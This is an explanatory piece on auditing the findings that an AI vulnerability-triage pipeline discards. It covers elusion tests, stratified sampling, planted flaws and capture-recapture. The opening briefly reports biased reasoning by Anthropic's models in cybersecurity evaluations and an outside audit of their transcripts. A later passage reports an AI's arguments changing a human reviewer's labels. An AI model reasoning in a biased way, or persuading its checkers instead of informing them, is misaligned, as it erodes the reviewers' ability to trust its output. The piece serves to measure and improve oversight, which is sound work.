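When Anthropic investigated incidents from cybersecurity evaluations of its models, it identified biased reasoning as a recurring fault. No program can test for biased reasoning, so Anthropic has arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. The extra transcripts are important because transcripts selected for incidents can't show how often the model reasons this way in ordinary work.

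## How can the discarded findings be audited?

In April 2026, a flaw in the colour-management library lcms2 received the official number CVE-2026-41254. Agents in Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote pipeline had proposed it, but every reviewer had rejected it. The reviewers thought an attacker would need an input of at least 174 megabytes to trigger the flaw, and they saw no plausible way to deliver one.

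Agarwal overrode the rejection and had another agent search for other combinations of dimensions that would cause the same error, rather than judge the report again. The agent found a trigger of only 4.8 kilobytes. *CVE-2026-41254* (NVD, 2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the flaw to the program checking whether a number is too large only after multiplying. NVD later raised the severity score from 4.0 (medium) to 7.5 (high), according to Agarwal's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *lcms2 <= 2.18 CubeSize() integer overflow*.

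One rescue proves that the pipeline can lose a serious finding, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because Agarwal did not measure how many of the other roughly 135 rejected candidates were real. To estimate that rate, a team has to check rejected candidates that nobody has a particular reason to think are real.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually have a biopsy, while most of the others don't. A study that counts only patients who had a biopsy will include most of the cases the test caught but few of those it missed, so it overestimates the test's hit rate. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

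Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease confirmed | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a hit rate of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which assumes that patients without a biopsy are ill at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. The last column gives the estimated number of ill patients in each group, which is the group's size multiplied by the share of its biopsied patients who were ill. The corrected hit rate is 67 / 117, or 57%.

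For a filter, the correction is

hit rate = real passed / (real passed + real discarded)

where each number is an estimate for the whole group. Suppose the staff in the running example check all 1,400 passed candidates and 172 random discards, and find one real candidate among the discards. The uncorrected hit rate is 450 / 451, or 99.8%. Each checked discard stands for 50 others like it, since 8,600 / 172 is 50, so the corrected hit rate is 450 / 500, or 90%.

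That estimate is exactly right, but only because the sample happened to contain one real candidate. With none, the corrected hit rate would have been 100%, and with two, 82%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom were checked. The correction was nearly right on average, but the results varied as much as those of a fully checked study with 100 patients. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

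According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the correction also assumes that only the test result determines who gets checked. If that holds, a team can calculate precision and the share of negative results that are correct directly from the checked candidates. In an example by Alonzo, these rates were 47% and 98%, whether the calculation used every patient or only those whose disease status had been checked.

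Discards that people choose to reopen are often unrepresentative of the rest, because people pick the ones that look interesting. Suppose 8,600 discards contain 50 real findings. Engineers reopen 43 that look interesting, and five turn out to be real. Applying that rate to all the discards would give an estimate of 1,000 missed findings instead of 50. A team can still use the five findings, but it should leave them out of the estimate unless they also turn up in a random sample.

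### Elusion tests

Lawyers have long checked random samples of discards. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the other side's requests, and software discards most of them before anyone reads them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, an article for lawyers and judges by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, uses the term *elusion* for the share of discarded documents that are relevant, also called the false omission rate. Lawyers call a random check of the discards an *elusion test*.

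In the running example, 50 of the 8,600 discards are real. A random sample of 300 discards has a 17% chance of containing none of them, so finding none doesn't prove that the filter caught every real finding. If a random sample of n discards contains no real findings, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all the discards are real. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, or 86 missed findings.

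| Discards checked | Chance of finding none of the 50 | Most misses that an empty sample allows | Lowest hit rate that it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 258 | 64% |
| 300 | 17% | 86 | 84% |
| 500 | 5% | 52 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 26 | 95% |

An estimate from a sample that does contain real findings is also imprecise. If the team finds two in 300, its best estimate is 57 missed findings, but the number could plausibly be from about 7 to 205, which puts the hit rate between 69% and 98%. Measuring the hit rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 1,750 checks, more than the staff need to review every passed candidate.

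*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from passed candidates alone, however many there are, can't put a useful limit on the number of missed findings. It also proves that ruling out m missed findings takes a number of checks roughly proportional to the number of discards divided by m. A simple random sample of the discards achieves this rate when it contains no real findings. Making the audit adaptive or including labels for every passed candidate doesn't fundamentally improve the rate.

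These proofs hold regardless of how hard the missed findings are to recognise or how their scores are distributed. A team that knows more can run fewer checks on average, but it then relies on that knowledge being right.

Random audits are also an inefficient way to find flaws. The staff in the example check about three passed candidates for each real finding, but they would have to check 172 random discards to find one. The audit is worthwhile because the team learns about the other 8,300 discards and can make changes based on what it learns.

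The miss rate can be high even when few of the discards are real findings. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which only 5% of the discarded documents are relevant, but the search has found just 55% of the relevant documents because it discarded nine times as many documents as it selected. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a case decided in Illinois in 2023, one side sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, according to the opinion on FindLaw. That rate is less than a tenth of a percent, but it suggests about 490 missed documents, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,780. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search had already found.

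The team also has to fix the filter, or a short list of possible settings, before it looks at the audit labels, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require. Suppose it instead samples 300 discarded findings, finds that one is real, adjusts the filter slightly and draws a new sample, stopping when a sample contains no real findings. Even if the adjustments do nothing, five tries give it a 60% chance of getting such a sample. Once the team uses a sample to improve the filter, it needs a new sample to measure the improved filter, and it should report the old samples too.

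### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Most missed findings probably have scores just below the cut-off. Suppose the 860 discards with the highest scores contain 40 of the 50 real findings, and the other 7,740 contain the remaining ten. A random sample of 300 from all the discards would include only about 30 of those 860.

In a *stratified* sample, the team draws a set number of candidates from each group. If it checks 150 from each, every checked candidate in the top group represents 860 / 150, or about 5.7 candidates, and every one in the lower group represents 7,740 / 150, or 51.6. Statisticians call this weighting by *inverse probability*, because each weight is one divided by the candidate's chance of selection. If the team finds seven real candidates in the top group and none in the lower one, it estimates 7 × 5.7, or about 40 missed findings.

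The estimate's typical error falls from about 37 missed findings with a simple random sample to about 26. A simple random sample would need to be twice as large to match that precision.

Stratified sampling helps only if the scores are informative. The lower-scoring group also contains the filter's most confident mistakes, and a stratified sample includes fewer findings from that group than a simple random sample of the same size. If a sample of 150 from the group contains no real findings, the filter could still have missed about 155 there. One real finding in the sample would raise the estimate of missed findings from 40 to 92 and lower the estimated hit rate from 92% to 83%.

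The lower group is worth checking, even though 150 checks in this example have an 82% chance of finding none of the ten real candidates. The lcms2 finding would probably have been in this group, because the reviewers had rejected it unanimously. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise lawyers to keep sampling low-ranked documents, because software that always puts the most promising documents first can repeatedly miss the same kind of document.

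The team could group the discards by programming language, by the agent that proposed them or by the reason for rejection, as well as by score. If an audit finds a real flaw that the filter rejected because the trigger was too large, the team can search all the other discards rejected for that reason. It should count any further flaws separately, because it didn't select those discards at random.

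If the filter discarded 50 real findings, but 20 of them describe flaws the team already knows about from other reports, the team has lost at most 30 flaws. An auditor who confirms that a discarded finding is real should also check whether the team already knows about the flaw, and the team should report both numbers.

### Losses elsewhere in the pipeline

A random sample of the filter's discards misses real findings lost elsewhere in the pipeline. Suppose the reviewers in the running example wrongly dismiss 45 of the 450 real candidates that pass the filter. The pipeline then delivers 405 of the 500 real candidates, or 81%. But a perfect audit of the filter's discards would find only the 50 that the filter missed, so the team would calculate a hit rate of 405 / 455, or 89%.

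Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 legal review study by the law firm Redgrave, in which software ranked 45,004 documents and 24 people reviewed those it selected. A sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents, which suggested that the review had found 100% of them. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the entire collection, which suggested that the review had found only 64%. The reviewers had wrongly marked the missing documents irrelevant, so the first check, which sampled only the software's discards, could not find them.

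The 64% is uncertain because the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The true figure could plausibly be between 52% and 75%, and even 75% is well below 100%.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, cites an earlier comparison in which checking only the software's discards overstated the hit rate by 16 to 36 percentage points. In two recent cases, one about Uber and the other about insulin prices, US courts rejected plans to sample only the software's discards and also required samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected.

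A triage pipeline can lose findings at even more points. Cloudflare's validator rejects candidates, its agents merge apparent duplicates and set aside reports as misfiled or low-risk, and engineers can dismiss what remains. Two different flaws in the same function could be mistakenly merged into one report. The team needs to either sample randomly from each group of discarded or merged findings, or draw one random sample from all the original candidates and trace what happened to those. The single sample is simpler, but if 5% of candidates are real, the team must check about 20 for every real one.

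### Who should label the sample

When real findings are rare, a few mistakes by the person labelling the sample can badly distort the estimate. Suppose an auditor recognises every real finding among the discards but also labels 1% of the false ones as real. Across all the discards, that adds about 86 false misses to the 50 actual ones, and the estimated hit rate falls from 90% to 77%. The team should have a second person check every apparent miss, which takes little time because a sample of 300 will usually contain only a few.

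An auditor who spends five minutes on a discarded finding will often agree with the filter, even when the finding is real, because both are looking at the same report. The reviewers of the lcms2 flaw were right that a 174-megabyte trigger would be hard to deliver, and another careful reading of the report might have led to the same verdict. The verdict changed because an agent searched for a smaller trigger. An audited discard should therefore get at least as much work as a candidate that passes, including an attempt to reproduce the finding. If some candidates remain unresolved after the audit, the team can calculate the hit rate twice, counting them first as false and then as real.

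Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that auditors first label documents without knowing the earlier verdict, then review the disagreements with the verdict in view and record every label they change. A triage team can hide the verdicts by mixing discards with passed candidates. Mixing also keeps real candidates from being extremely rare, and the studies of visual search found that extreme rarity can make people reluctant to report one.

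The second look needs care because the AI's arguments could sway the reviewer. In the Redgrave study, the expert first marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant without seeing the AI's reasoning. After reading the AI's arguments about some of the others, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed 12% of the relevant documents the first time. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected him or only persuaded him. The study also didn't test whether the AI's arguments could talk him out of correct labels.

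The best person to audit a discarded software finding knows the program, didn't build the filter and can run tests. Maintainers know most about what their software should allow, but they are short of time, and reviewing hundreds of discards that are almost all false would be a poor use of it. An outside security firm can do most of the review and send the maintainers only the apparent misses that depend on the program's intended behaviour.

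### Why another model is a poor auditor

A second model could label all 8,600 discards in a few hours. Suppose it has the same error rates as the filter in the running example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. It would approve 45 of the 50 real findings among the discards, but also 855 of the 8,550 false ones. Counting all 900 as missed findings would lead to an estimated hit rate of 33% for the filter, when the actual rate is 90%.

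If the two models share some of their mistakes, as judges did in the studies of panels, the second model also misses more of the real discards. With the error correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, it would approve only about 27 of the 50 real discards, together with about 521 false ones. The other 23 would have two rejections each, and people would be less likely to look at them.

A second model is more useful for choosing which discards people should check. In the example with shared mistakes, about 5% of the 548 discarded findings that it approves are real, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The team can treat these two groups as strata and sample the first more heavily. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, also combines the model's labels with a few human labels.

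Giving a model a different task may also work better than asking for another opinion. Agarwal suggests sending every unanimously rejected finding to a "resurrection" agent, which sees none of the earlier discussion and must try to confirm the finding. A similar process recovered the lcms2 flaw, although Agarwal has not tested it as a regular step. Such an agent will argue for many false findings, so it should be required to produce new evidence, such as a smaller trigger, before a candidate returns to the queue.

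### Planted findings

A team can measure a hit rate without searching for misses by putting known real cases into the pipeline and counting how many come out. Adding reports of known flaws to the candidate queue tests the filter alone, while planting flaws in a program tests the agents and the filter together. Researchers use the second approach in audits of AI models when they implant a behaviour for the agents to find.

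Testing the filter with reports of known flaws takes much less work than an elusion test. If a team adds 50 such reports to the candidates and the filter passes 45, its hit rate for reports of that kind is plausibly between 78% and 97%. A random sample would need about 1,000 candidates to contain 50 real findings.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a test of the company's multi-agent system on StorageDrive, a sample device driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities. The system uses more than 100 specialised agents. Some search the code, others argue for and against each candidate, and a final stage tries to trigger the flaw. Microsoft uses the driver in job interviews with security researchers and has never published it, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The system reported all 21 vulnerabilities and no false positives.

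If the true hit rate for such flaws were below about 87%, a perfect score on 21 independent cases would happen less than 5% of the time. The result therefore supports a hit rate of at least 87% for the whole system. The filter's hit rate on these flaws must be at least as high, because a flaw had to pass every stage to count.

That limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones. An interviewer needs flaws that a good candidate has a fair chance of spotting, while many people have already missed the flaws that remain in heavily reviewed code. The test was also a single run on one small target. Flaws in the same driver may be easier or harder as a group, so the 21 cases provide less information than 21 flaws from different programs would.

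Testing the filter on easy cases can greatly overstate its hit rate. Suppose half of the 500 real candidates in the running example are obvious and half are subtle, and the filter passes 98% of the obvious ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Its overall hit rate is 90%, but a test with only obvious cases would measure 98%. Adding more obvious cases would make the team more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

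Microsoft also tested the system on old versions of two Windows components, using flaws that the company had confirmed over five years. The system found 27 of 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. These flaws arose naturally, so they are a better guide to difficulty. The samples are small, though, and the same calculation as before gives lower bounds of about 84% and 65% on the hit rates.

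The old flaws may also have been easier for this system to find than new ones will be. Microsoft built its agents from research on past vulnerabilities and their patches. It also wrote a special tool for proving flaws in the component with 28 cases, and credits part of the 96% to it. Microsoft cautions that the result doesn't predict how many of the next flaws the system will find. A list of confirmed flaws also excludes any that nobody has found.

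A team can make its planted cases more realistic by reusing real findings that an earlier version of the filter wrongly discarded. The original lcms2 report, with its 174-megabyte trigger, would be a good test, as long as the models have not learned about the flaw from public sources. The planted reports should resemble the agents' current work, because a filter might accept an expert's polished report but reject an agent's report of the same flaw. The team also needs a private list of the planted cases so that it can remove them before they reach the maintainers.

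Planted cases, like the frozen test sets described earlier, are most useful for detecting changes in the filter. A team still needs occasional random samples of the discards to estimate the actual hit rate on natural findings.

### Estimating a total from two searches

*Capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates how many findings two separate searches have both missed. Suppose one team confirms 60 real flaws in a program and another confirms 50, of which 30 are the same. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 60 / 0.6, or 100 in total. In general,

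estimated total = first count × second count / number shared

Together the teams found 80 different flaws, so the estimate implies that 20 remain.

The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. That is rarely true, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose the program really has 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard. The first team finds 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, and the second finds 75% and 12.5%. On average, they find 60 and 50 flaws, with 30 in common, as before. The formula therefore still estimates that 20 flaws remain unfound, when the true number is 120.

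Two filters that share mistakes cause the same problem. In the running example, two filters with an error correlation of 0.391 would each pass 450 real candidates, and about 423 would pass both. The formula gives a total of about 479 real candidates, which implies that only two were missed by both filters, when the actual number is 23.

The estimate can also be too high. If a pipeline shows its agents where earlier ones have searched, as Cloudflare's does, their findings will overlap less. The two teams above might then have only ten flaws in common, and the formula would give a total of 300. Counting two reports of the same flaw as separate flaws also raises the estimate.

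In Anthropic's comparison of independent and coordinating agents, the coordinating group reported 266 vulnerabilities, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The formula gives a total of about 465, which would leave roughly 190 that neither group found. Because the smaller search had only 21 findings, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 340 to 780, even if the method's assumptions hold. They probably don't, since agents that run on similar models are likely to find the same easy flaws, so the true total could be even higher.

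Because easy flaws are such a common problem, a team can usually treat the estimate as a rough minimum, provided the two searches did not tend to cover different areas. The estimate is more trustworthy if the searches use very different methods, such as AI agents that read code and a conventional tool that runs the program on random inputs.

### Findings that no agent proposed

An audit of discards can't find flaws that never became candidates. Suppose the code in the running example contains 1,000 real flaws, and the agents proposed 500 of them. The filter passes 90% of those, so people see 450, or 45% of all the flaws. Even an audit that recovered every real flaw the filter discarded would raise this only to 50%.

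Planting flaws in the code and using capture-recapture both give some information about the search. When an outsider later reports a flaw in code that the agents have already searched, the team can also check whether it is among the old discards. This requires keeping every discarded report, with the reason for its rejection and the version of the code.

Suppose outsiders report 20 such flaws in a year, and the team finds three of them among its discards and no record of the other 17. The filter wrongly discarded three, and the agents never proposed the rest. These 20 are only the flaws that outsiders found, so they don't show how many remain. But they suggest that this team should improve its agents' search before it makes the filter more lenient.
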